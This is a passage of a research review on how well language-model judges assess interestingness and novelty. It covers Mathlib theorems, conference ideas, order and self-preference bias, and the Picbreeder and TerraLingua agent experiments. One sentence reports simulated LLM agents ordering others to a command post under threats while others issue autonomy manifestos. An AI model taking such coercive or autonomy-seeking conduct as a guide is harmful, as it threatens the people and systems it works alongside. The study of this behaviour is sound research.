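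The part of this argument about lists is weaker than the part about names. Textbooks often repeat undergraduate theorems, so a model that only remembered statements might do as well on the curriculum as on the landmarks. Either way, the judge's advantage comes from knowing which theorems people have already chosen. The question it answered may have encouraged this, since a scale that runs up to "a famous landmark theorem" partly measures reputation.

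### Selections made after training

A search needs a judge that can recognise value before anyone else has. In three tests, Gangloff tried to get closer to this by predicting choices that people made later.

The first test uses Mathlib's own history. Gangloff took the curated lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and tested how well the features and the judge could predict which unlisted theorems would be added later. The features scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge between 0.85 and 0.89. But most of the added theorems were classics, such as Roth's theorem, that mathematicians had valued long before they were listed. The test shows that the judge can predict which theorems curators will eventually add, which takes the same knowledge of the canon.

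The second test uses citations. In 4,244 papers, Gangloff looked for results that later papers cited by number, as in "Theorem 3.2", and compared them with uncited results from the same paper. The judge scored 0.591 and the features 0.569. A ranking based on which results the original authors put in the introduction, and on whether they called a result a theorem or a lemma, scored 0.625. Adding the judge and the features improved this by only 0.025.

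The third test checks whether the judge relies on memory. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the language models in the study were released, and again tried to predict which results the authors stated in the introduction. The judge scored 0.702, against 0.674 on older papers from the same categories. Since it can't have read the new papers, it doesn't depend on having seen a particular paper before. The improvement probably reflects better data, because the older papers were often missing parts of their text.

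This is the best evidence that a judge can assess unfamiliar mathematics, but the task is easier than the judge's task in a search. A mathematician had already chosen the topic, proved the results and written the paper around a main result. The judge only had to distinguish that result from the supporting ones.

### What is knowing the canon worth?

Two further experiments come closer to what a search has to do. In the first, a language model wrote variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, for instance by restricting the theorem to a special case or weakening its conclusion. Gangloff kept only the variants that a program could prove, then asked the judge which theorem in each group mathematicians had singled out. Even after trivial variants were removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in only 45 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent for a random choice.

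The features at first did better, scoring 62 per cent. Gangloff traced this to features that measure how surprising a statement is given the text before it in the file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem they kept, so it reveals the answer. Without those features, and with trivial variants included again, the score was 33 per cent, against 21 for a random choice. That score came mostly from recognising the habits of the model that wrote the variants.

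A search whose generator keeps making small changes to old finds will produce many groups of similar results. OMNI's judge could discard "collect 9 coal" because its examples marked repeats as boring, but here the judge had to pick the one worth having from several similar theorems, and it failed more often than it succeeded. Some of the variants may have been just as good as the originals, so the true error rate could be lower.

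The second experiment tested how well the judge could pick out the 2,735 definitions, of about 43,000, that Mathlib's documentation lists as main definitions. The judge scored 0.549, close to chance. The features did little better, at 0.609, while a definition's later use scored 0.677. For theorems, later use had added nothing to the other features. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do next, whereas they value a theorem for what it contains. Definitions are therefore the closest thing in these data to stepping stones, and the judge could hardly tell the important ones from the rest. Gangloff also tried to predict from a definition's form how widely people would use it later, but the form added nothing once its current use was known.

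A judge that can recognize what mathematicians have valued is still useful to a search, because it can discard most routine lemmas and might help to spot rediscoveries. But a judge that rewards resemblance to the canon may score a rediscovery higher than anything new. AM, a 1970s program that used rules of thumb to build concepts, rediscovered prime numbers, and a judge like Gangloff's would presumably have scored them highly. A search for new mathematics therefore needs a separate check that a result is not already known.

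It is unclear whether more capable mathematics models will be better judges of interestingness. In the Fields Institute talk *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, a reply to an essay by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, the speaker argues that the ability to prove statements is closely tied to knowing which are worth proving, so a program that can't tell interesting statements from boring ones will be very limited in what it can prove. If that is right, models should become better judges as they become better provers. The ratings of contest problems suggest otherwise, since o3 and GPT-5 matched the spread of people's opinions much worse than Mistral 7B, which couldn't reliably write a valid problem. But the speaker's claim is about finding proofs, while the ratings measure what people enjoy, so a model could be excellent at judging which lemmas are worth proving and still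 disagree with people about which puzzles are interesting.

Gangloff suggests giving each new definition a trial period, in which the search tries to build theorems with it before deciding whether it was worth having. This would be slower than having a model judge the definition immediately, and the archive would have to hold many definitions that turn out to be useless, but the decision would be based on evidence instead of a prediction. FERMAT, a system in which a language model writes programs that score concepts, already selects those programs by what they lead a search to discover.

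## How stable are the judgments, and do models favour their own output?

Gangloff asked a judge one fixed question about each theorem. A different wording might have produced different ratings, and a search that calls its judge thousands of times needs ratings that don't depend on such details. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested this for research ideas in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* by changing one detail of the judging at a time. Their judges rated only novelty, which is half of interestingness, but systems that generate research ideas often filter them with this kind of judge.

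### Ideas that reviewers had already assessed

To score a judge, Sternlicht and colleagues needed ideas whose novelty was reasonably clear. They used submissions to the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, because its reviews are public. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage where a reviewer said a contribution was or wasn't new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

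An idea counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. An idea counted as lacking novelty if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 that lacked novelty. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

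In the human-only test, the novel ideas compete with the disputed ones. The second test replaces the disputed ideas with 154 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, given only the name of a research area and an instruction to propose a novel idea. No reviewer had read these ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated paper it competed with.

A computer science professor checked this assumption on 30 pairs, without knowing which idea was human. Opus 4.6 had judged 25 of them wrongly, and the assumption was most likely to fail on those. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and found none of the generated ideas novel. The professor called one of them, a model that tracks which events in a video cause which sounds, a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques. This is good support for the labels, but it is one person's opinion, and an expert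 may recognise a model's style.

### Six verdicts on one pair

The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sternlicht and colleagues chose these over newer models because they wanted judges whose training data ended before the submission deadline.

In single-idea judging, the model decides whether an idea is novel enough for a top conference, and the majority of three calls counts. In paired judging, it picks the more novel of two ideas. It does this three times with one idea first and three times with the other first, and the idea with more votes wins. Suppose A is a reviewed paper and B a generated idea:

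| | Votes with A first | Votes with B first | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A, A, B | A, B, A | 4 to 2 | A wins |
| Pair 2 | A, A, A | B, B, B | 3 to 3 | Tie |
| Pair 3 | A, B, A | B, A, B | 3 to 3 | Tie |

The judge always chose whichever idea came first on pair 2, but its choices on pair 3 were inconsistent. Both pairs ended in a tie, so a tie alone can't distinguish these two behaviours. A judge that chose at random on every call would tie on about 31 per cent of pairs (20 in 64).

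The next table gives each judge's scores in the reference setup, which has detailed instructions and no access to related papers. Scores for single ideas are F1 out of 100, averaged over novel and non-novel ideas. Scores for pairs are the percentage the judge got right, counting ties as failures.

| Judge | Single, human only | Single, with generated ideas | Pairs, human only | Pairs, with generated ideas |
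|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

These scores are modest, given that the ideas came from opposite ends of the ratings. In paired judging, five of the six judges were less accurate when the alternative was a generated idea than when it was a human idea that reviewers had criticised, even though the generator was an older model working without any help. On the pairs with generated ideas, Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, tied 35 per cent of the time and chose the generated idea in the rest.

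### What a change of wording does

The reference prompt defines novelty and warns the judge not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues compared it with five other prompts, each of which a researcher might reasonably have written for the same purpose, and also varied the rest of the setup. The results below are for pairs with generated ideas, again as the percentage right:

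| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 63 | 86 | 63 | 76 | 78 |
| No warnings about trivial combinations | 18 | 48 | 81 | 53 | 64 | 68 |
| No definition of novelty | 23 | 57 | 82 | 58 | 75 | 80 |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not: which? | 60 | 92 | 100 | 79 | 82 | 94 |
| Which idea is novel? | 36 | 58 | 73 | 56 | 76 | 41 |
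| Reviewers judged one idea more novel: which? | 33 | 60 | 79 | 51 | 59 | 60 |
| Five related abstracts supplied | 52 | 79 | 86 | 63 | 75 | 73 |
| Low reasoning effort | n/a | 69 | 85 | 59 | 76 | 75 |
| Ideas rewritten as short plans | 28 | 58 | 80 | 62 | 73 | 80 |
| Two calls per pair instead of six | 30 | 55 | 84 | 58 | 69 | 74 |

The main result is in the fourth and fifth rows. Both prompts ask for the novel idea, but in the first the judge is also told that conference reviewers found one of the two novel and the other not. Without that information, GPT-5.4's score fell from 93.5 to 40.9 per cent, and its verdict changed on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. This second figure doesn't depend on the labels, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

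Mentioning reviewers does not by itself produce the high scores. The prompt in the sixth row also mentions them but asks which idea they found *more* novel, and every judge did far worse with it than with the fourth. The fourth prompt also hardly helped on human-only pairs, where it moved each judge's score by less than four points from the reference. The prompt may lead the judge to look for the idea that resembles a successful submission, which is easy when the other idea is generated. If so, Opus 4.6's perfect score partly measures how well it recognises real papers.

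Sternlicht and colleagues tested part of this explanation by rewriting every idea as a plan with two fields, purpose and mechanism, which removes most differences of style. The prompts still moved the scores in the same directions, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 22 per cent when it was asked simply which idea was novel, so style doesn't explain the changes. But the plans keep each idea's content, and models may still recognise published ideas by how specific they are.

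Which judge looks more reliable also depends on the test data. On human-only pairs, Opus 4.6 fell about 21 points without the information about reviewers and GPT-5.4 only 7, which made GPT-5.4 look steadier. On generated ideas, however, GPT-5.4 was the less steady of the two. Open-ended search mostly calls for tests on generated ideas, because its candidates come from a model.

Single-idea judging, which is closer to an archive's decision to keep or reject, was also unstable. Removing the prompt's warnings about trivial combinations raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points in the test with generated ideas and lowered Opus 4.5's by 8.2. A prompt that works for one judge can therefore fail when a newer model replaces it.

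### Why more information and more effort helped little

The five abstracts of related papers, which should make old ideas easier to recognise, raised scores on pairs by 16 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5. They made no difference to two other judges and lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points. To find out why GPT-5.4 did worse, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which it judged a single idea correctly in all three calls without the abstracts and wrongly in all three with them.

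With some novel ideas, the judge matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the whole as a simple combination, although reviewers had praised that combination. With generated ideas, it made the opposite error and called unoriginal proposals novel. For example, one proposal linked taste and smell to pictures, text and sound. GPT-5.4 recognised it as a broad mixture of known parts when judging without the abstracts, but called it novel when given them, because none of the five papers covered the whole proposal.

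OMNI-EPIC's judge compares each new task with its ten nearest neighbours in the archive, so it may also wrongly accept a task that mixes several old ones, because no single neighbour contains the whole mixture.

Stronger retrieval did not fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 78 on single ideas in the test with generated ideas. It scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Reasoning effort also mattered little, since reducing it lowered scores by at most about seven points and sometimes raised them.

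Two purpose-built evaluators did worse than an ordinary prompt. Idea Novelty Checker finds, filters and ranks papers before it judges an idea, and the novelty judge from AI-Scientist searches the literature repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Running on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, both scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest prompted setup, which cost up to 32 times less.

Part of the gap may come from each evaluator's threshold for calling an idea novel. With GPT-5.4 on the generated set, the AI-Scientist judge had an F1 of 26 on novel ideas and 70 on the others, so it rejected too many novel ideas. Idea Novelty Checker had the opposite pattern, with 69 and 37. Different thresholds might improve both evaluators, but a researcher would need labelled ideas to set them.

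### Comparing two generators

Researchers often use a judge to decide whether one system produces more novel ideas than another, so Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas by Opus 4.5 with ideas by Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38 per cent of the pairs under the reference prompt and 67 per cent when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea novel. No prompt moved the GPT judges' totals by more than about 7 points. A reported gain in novelty may therefore be smaller than the change another prompt would cause.

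Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges and experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same ideas. They gave GPT-5.5 the background papers behind a published study and asked it for five research questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared these with the question the study had pursued. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated at least one of GPT-5.5's questions less obvious than the study's in 27 per cent of cases. When they saw all six questions together, the figure rose to 49 per cent.

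Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. One expert preferred the authors' question in 78 per cent of cases and the other in 56 per cent. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82 per cent of the same cases, and DeepSeek in 52 per cent. The experts found many of the generated questions less original, too close to the background papers, and more like small tweaks to existing ideas than broader research directions.

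The comparison favours GPT-5.5 because the best of its five questions is compared with only one other question. If all six were equally good and the scores never tied, one of GPT-5.5's would come top five times in six. Picking the highest-scoring question also favours questions the judges overrated, and the experts didn't share those errors. This probably exaggerates the disagreement between judges and experts, but a search that keeps its highest-rated candidates selects them in the same way.

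### Order effects

A judge has an order effect if its choice depends on which candidate comes first. The standard test is to swap the candidates and ask again. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures the effect as the distance between 50 per cent and the share of verdicts that go to the first position, over both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no effect, at 0.002, while the small Qwen 3 8B reached 0.192, so one position won about 69 per cent of the time. Larger models generally had smaller effects, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 0.05 or more.

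The direction of the order effect isn't stable either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model usually favoured the second. Among 329 pairs that showed an order effect or inconsistency, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 273 times and whichever came first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and the counts were 794 and 1. A correction worked out on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

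The order in which a judge sees the candidates matters most when they are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Candidates are often this close in a search that creates new ones by varying earlier finds.

### Do models prefer their own work?

In most of the systems described so far, one model writes the candidates and the same model or a similar one judges them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) gave an early reason for concern about this setup. All three models it tested could tell their own texts from others' more than half the time without special training. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own texts, the models' preference for those texts rose or fell in proportion.

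But a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or choose badly because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from these explanations by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse. They then replaced that answer with another model's equally bad one and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

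Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with an average probability of 62 per cent. It voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43 per cent, so only the 19-point difference was self-preference. The same correction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference from 35.5 points to 0.3. Over all the experiments, about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference was ordinary uncertainty. The rest was concentrated in larger models and in certain tasks. The judges are mostly from 2024, and the subjective tasks relied on other models to decide which answer was better.

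Newer models still show the effect in at least one field. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For an answer by model $j$, the bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

where $J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives the answer, with 1 as the best. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 1. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model gets no credit for simply writing better ones.

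A test closer to judging interest found no such bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so no model had written any of the text being judged. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. This preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. On originality, judges rated their own selections slightly lower.

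The two results are compatible if the preference is mainly for a writing style or for what an answer emphasises. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) supports this for creative ideas. Three automatic scorers, including ChatGPT-4o, rated machine-made ideas for unusual uses of objects above human ones, but the pattern reversed once the analysis controlled for how elaborate the ideas were. The bias may be negligible where answers can be checked. GPT-5.4 showed no overall preference for its own work on tool-calling tasks in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026).

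Hiding authorship still matters. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection "your own selection" or "another language model", all ten judges scored it higher under the first label, whoever had made it, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A program can avoid this effect by leaving the source out of the prompt.

If one model writes all the candidates in a search, its self-preference as a judge would raise all their scores together, making it easier to enter the archive without changing which candidate ranks first. It would, however, distort comparisons with human-made items or another generator's output. Using a different judge from the same model family may not solve this. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that rate image captions, most of the Qwen models also favoured captions by others in their family.

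### What pooling can remove

Pooling several verdicts reduces chance variation, and asking in both orders turns a consistent order effect into a tie instead of a false win. But pooling can't correct an error that the judge tends to repeat. If each call is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.648. If each call is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single call.

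Sternlicht and colleagues' results fit this account. On pairs with generated ideas, cutting the calls from six to two lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points when ties counted as failures, but by at most 2.6 points when ties earned half a mark. The extra calls therefore mostly settled ties, without making the judges much better at recognising novelty. GPT-5.4's drop to 41 per cent happened with all six calls pooled.

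Pooling judgments from different models can also cancel errors specific to one model, but only where the models err differently. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families. Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with each other on 52 per cent of the research-question comparisons, but with the experts on only 22 to 40 per cent, so combining them would have kept much of their shared error. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates order effects separately for several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the judges' verdicts with people's preferences.

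## Do the archives keep producing variety?

A perfectly consistent judge could still fill an archive with near-copies. If it rates pictures of foxes as interesting, it may accept the fortieth fox for the same reasons as the first. This growing similarity among an archive's items is called homogenization. Saturation is a different problem, in which new kinds of items appear less and less often as a run goes on, until there are almost none.

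An archive can be homogenizing or saturated without being both. If 95 of every 100 new pictures are foxes and the other five always show things the archive has never held, it is homogenizing but not saturated. If it holds equal numbers of foxes, boats and faces, and keeps adding only those three in equal numbers, it is saturated but not homogenizing. Deleting the surplus foxes would fix the first archive, but the second needs a new source of pictures.

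### Measuring variety

Most measures of variety start from embeddings. The covering radius, for example, describes how widely an archive spreads. A program picks one item at random, then repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything it has picked, until it has $k$ representatives. It then draws a sphere of the same size around each representative and enlarges the spheres until they contain the whole archive. The final radius is

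$$r_k = \max_{x \in A}\ \min_{c \in C}\ \mathrm{dist}(x, c)$$

where $A$ is the archive and $C$ is the set of representatives. For example, suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and $k = 2$. Starting from 0, the program adds 10. The item at 2 is then the farthest from any representative, so the radius is 2. If the middle items lay at 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the radius would be 0.2.

The Vendi score, the estimate of distinct items that Inch and colleagues computed for WANDER's pictures, can disagree sharply with the covering radius. An archive of 2,000 pictures might contain 1,900 copies of one fox and 100 pictures that are unrelated to the fox or to each other. With $k = 100$, its covering radius is as large as it would be for 2,000 unrelated pictures, because 100 small spheres can't cover 101 unrelated items. But its Vendi score is about 1.5, compared with 2,000 if all the pictures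 were unrelated. Like the cell coverage that Faldor and colleagues used for OMNI-EPIC, the covering radius therefore shows how far a search has ranged and is largely unaffected by copies.

A single reading of either measure can't show saturation, so a researcher has to track the measure through a run and see whether it stops rising. Another method is to have a model score each new item for novelty against everything that came before. Falling scores would suggest saturation if the judge's standards stay the same. That condition is hard to meet because the list of earlier items keeps growing, and a judge that overlooks matches in a long list will overrate the novelty of later items.

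Other measures assess the variety of a single generator's answers to one question. Sen, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use semantic entropy, which is high when the answers spread evenly over many different meanings. They checked it against human annotations, which has been done for few measures in this field.

### Picbreeder without people

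In May 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, replaced its human users with vision-language models, and compared the resulting archive with the one people had made. Random mutation and crossover still produce the new images, and the models only choose among them.

A session starts with 100 pictures from the shared archive:

- the 20 with the highest ratings
- the 20 best-rated among recent ones
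- the 20 that agents have branched from most often
- the 20 latest
- 20 drawn at random

The agent branches from one of these or starts from scratch, then breeds pictures 15 at a time, as the visitors did. After 20 generations it gives one a title and publishes it. Ten agents work in parallel. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5.

Earle and colleagues fixed the session length because agents that could choose when to stop published in quick succession, often submitting minor variations on a picture as separate contributions, even after warnings. Human sessions averaged about 22 generations, but half lasted 11 or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

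The models had more direction than Picbreeder's visitors did. Earle and colleagues intended to give minimal guidance, but their system prompt sets the goal of evolving pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects. This makes the search somewhat less open-ended and may partly explain why agents kept refining recognisable forms.

The default judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earle and colleagues ran each setting for 2,000 sessions, which produced 2,000 pictures, and repeated it with six random seeds. The human baseline comes from a dataset of 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry. Another baseline makes every decision at random, including which picture to branch from and which to publish.

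### What the four scores measure

Visual coverage is the covering radius of the pictures' embeddings, with $k = 100$. Semantic coverage is the radius calculated from embeddings of one-sentence descriptions of the pictures, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tree balance is higher when the branches of the archive's family tree are more even.

The fourth score, semantic recall, is meant to measure how many familiar things appear in the archive, but its definition in the main text can't be right. It adds up the cosine distance from each of 1,824 nouns to its closest picture. An archive full of good likenesses would therefore get a low total, yet Earle and colleagues treat higher as better. The reported values, between 0.079 and 0.089, are also far too small for such a sum. Cosine distance is one minus similarity, so if the best similarity were about 0.09 for each noun, the total would be around 1,660.

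Their appendix points to the likely explanation. It describes a companion measure, the average of each picture's best similarity to any noun, and contrasts it with recall, which starts from the nouns instead. On that reading, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{1824}\sum_{n}\ \max_{x \in A}\ \mathrm{sim}(n, x)$$

where $n$ runs over the nouns. This version can produce values near 0.09, and a higher value does mean that the archive depicts more of the nouns well. The main text probably describes the wrong formula, and the ranking of the results stands.

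### People, chance and Gemini

The table gives averages over the six seeds. The human figures come from a single archive, so they can't show how much archives vary from crowd to crowd.

| Who chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Chance, for every decision | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
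| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Default, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Default, with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Default, with ten remembered steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Default, with the whole session remembered | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Default, with 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
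| Default, with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The scores sit in a narrow range, so they are easier to compare as a share of the gap between chance and people. The default setting closed about three-quarters of that gap on recall, but only 3 per cent on visual coverage and about 11 per cent on semantic coverage, and both coverage gains are within the variation between runs. Gemini's choices, like people's, made the pictures look more like things, but only people's choices spread the archive further than chance did.

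The coverage scores probably overstate the variety in the default archives, because copies barely change the radius and these archives were full of them. Earle and colleagues found many dozens of insignificant variations on the same form. Foxes and fishbones recurred even among the 100 representatives, which the program had picked to be as far apart as possible.

The family trees were lopsided as well. Agents repeatedly branched from the same few favourites and started from scratch less often than people did. Two lines of descent that both end in a car show the difference. The human line runs from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model line runs from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and the car. This pair was hand-picked, but it fits the general account in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work.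 According to that account, the agents often refined an existing idea when people would have dropped it for something unexpected.

### Adding random choices

Earle and colleagues suspected that people's whims help them explore, so they replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. When a quarter were random, coverage rose by both measures and recall held steady. When three-quarters were random, visual coverage was no higher, recall dropped to 0.084 and the pictures were less sharp.

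The search still favoured some branches when the model decided only where to branch and how to rate, and every selection within a session was random. Tree balance was then 0.275, about half its value when every choice was random. Most of the lopsidedness therefore seems to come from the agent's choice of which earlier find to revisit, and an archive's stepping stones depend on that choice. The model improved recall only slightly, to 0.082 from 0.080 for pure chance.

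### Adding memory

Agents with no memory saw only the current 15 pictures, and their archives had the lowest semantic coverage of any setting, well below chance. The agents published duplicates, presumably because they couldn't tell that they were repeating a choice.

Remembering one step, the default setting, removed much of the problem. Remembering two lowered all three content scores. With ten, visual coverage was the lowest in the study, and several runs filled with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above, which hardly appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues suggest that a longer record reinforces goals the agent has already set itself.

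Remembering the whole session brought coverage back to roughly the default level, though no higher overall. This setting also included an instruction to identify the most similar picture in the archive, explain the difference and avoid publishing anything redundant. And it was the only setting in which the agent could still see its sample of the archive when publishing. In the default setting, the sample disappears after the first selection, so an agent choosing what to publish 20 generations later can't check whether the archive already has a similar picture. Showing the sample at that point, without the long record, would separate the effect of seeing the sample from that of remembering the session.

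### Adding personas

The original site had many visitors with different tastes. One prolific user, for example, kept to clean, minimal shapes. To imitate this variety, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 personality traits, such as searching for the exact yellow of a lemon rind or acting like a detective on a cold case. Each session drew one trait at random from a pool.

A pool of ten personas did not help. Each persona got about 200 sessions and could usually find some of its own earlier work in the sample and continue it. One persona, looking for the dry red of terracotta, filled part of the archive with almost identical squares of that colour.

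With 1,000 personas, each persona got about two sessions. It was unlikely to find a picture that matched its preferences among the 100 available, so it had to start from another persona's picture. Visual coverage rose to 0.665, close to the human figure. Semantic coverage reached 0.734, which is within the variation between runs of the human figure of 0.730.

Uninterpretable pictures inflate the semantic score. Fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that nobody can interpret made up 10 to 20 per cent of these archives and were almost absent elsewhere. They had by far the highest semantic coverage, so the setting that matched people did so partly because of them. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which people see as noise but a model matches to something. They propose captioning the same picture several times, which might expose the patterns because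 a picture of nothing in particular should get a different description each time.

### A newer model and a short run

Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both semantic recall and visual inspection. It showed what Earle and colleagues call deeper perfectionist fixations, and in archives of 500 sessions it often returned to mushroom-like forms. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two open models from the Qwen family collapsed into it completely. As with the judges of research ideas, the result may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will explore better.

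These runs are better evidence of homogenization than of saturation because they stopped at 2,000 pictures, about a fifth of the size of the human dataset. A run of about 10,000 pictures with full memory would cost around $10,000, and the project had already spent about $150,000 on calls to Gemini. Earle and colleagues say most of their settings deserve longer runs.

### A world with no judge in the loop

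*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, removes the judge from the search. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, send messages and reproduce, and each lives for at most 100 steps. They can also leave written notes, which later agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, controls each agent. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

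The archive consists of the agents' notes. Most were greetings, food locations and offers to cooperate, but agents also wrote a shared "collaboration wiki", rules for sharing energy, and plans that assigned a zone to each direction. Late in one run, around step 2,600, some agents ordered everybody to report to a command post. Others answered with manifestos for autonomy, and the orders were then repeated with threats.

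Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every note after the run, so its scores could not influence what the agents wrote. It compared each note with all the earlier ones in the run and rated it from 0 (redundant) to 5 (highly novel). The final score was the average of five such ratings. Because the scores are relative to earlier notes, a note can score well just by being early. "Hello, I'm alive!", written at step 0, got 5, a reminder about hazards at step 36 got 0.4, and "I will not be forgotten", at step 369, got 4.

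Most notes scored exactly 0. In the main condition, about 0.4 per cent of notes scored above 3. The share was about four times as high when food was plentiful (1.59 per cent) or when writing a note used energy (1.76 per cent). Populations with plentiful food died out sooner, after about 420 steps on average against 1,670 in the main condition, so they had less time to accumulate repeats. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because agents instructed to be creative died out soonest, after about 108 steps, and only 0.40 per cent of their notes scored above 3.

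Did novelty last? The main results pool all the scores from a condition, which doesn't show whether the high ones came early or late. The manifestos are an example of a new kind of note appearing late, but an example can't establish a rate. Two other findings bear on the question less directly:

- **Lines of descent.** Claude Haiku 4.5 traced which earlier notes had influenced each new one. The longest chain in the main condition averaged 175 notes. This shows that agents kept building on earlier work, but a survival guide that agents revise 175 times would also form such a chain.
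- **Complexity.** A score that combines rare words, compressed length, predictability and sentence structure kept growing, or levelled off at a higher value, in conditions where agents could reuse notes. Longer notes have a greater compressed length, so part of any growth may come from length alone.

*TerraLingua* interprets the combination of rare novelty and long chains as cumulative culture, and compares it with human technology, where most work is refinement. That is a reasonable reading of the chains, but by the judge's scores, nearly everything the agents added was already in the archive.

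### The same question a thousand times

A language model can reduce an archive's variety before any judge sees it. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, begin by noting that models often produce similar outputs when a task calls for a set of different ones. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history, and repeated the request 1,000 times. The 5,000 answers contained 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America.

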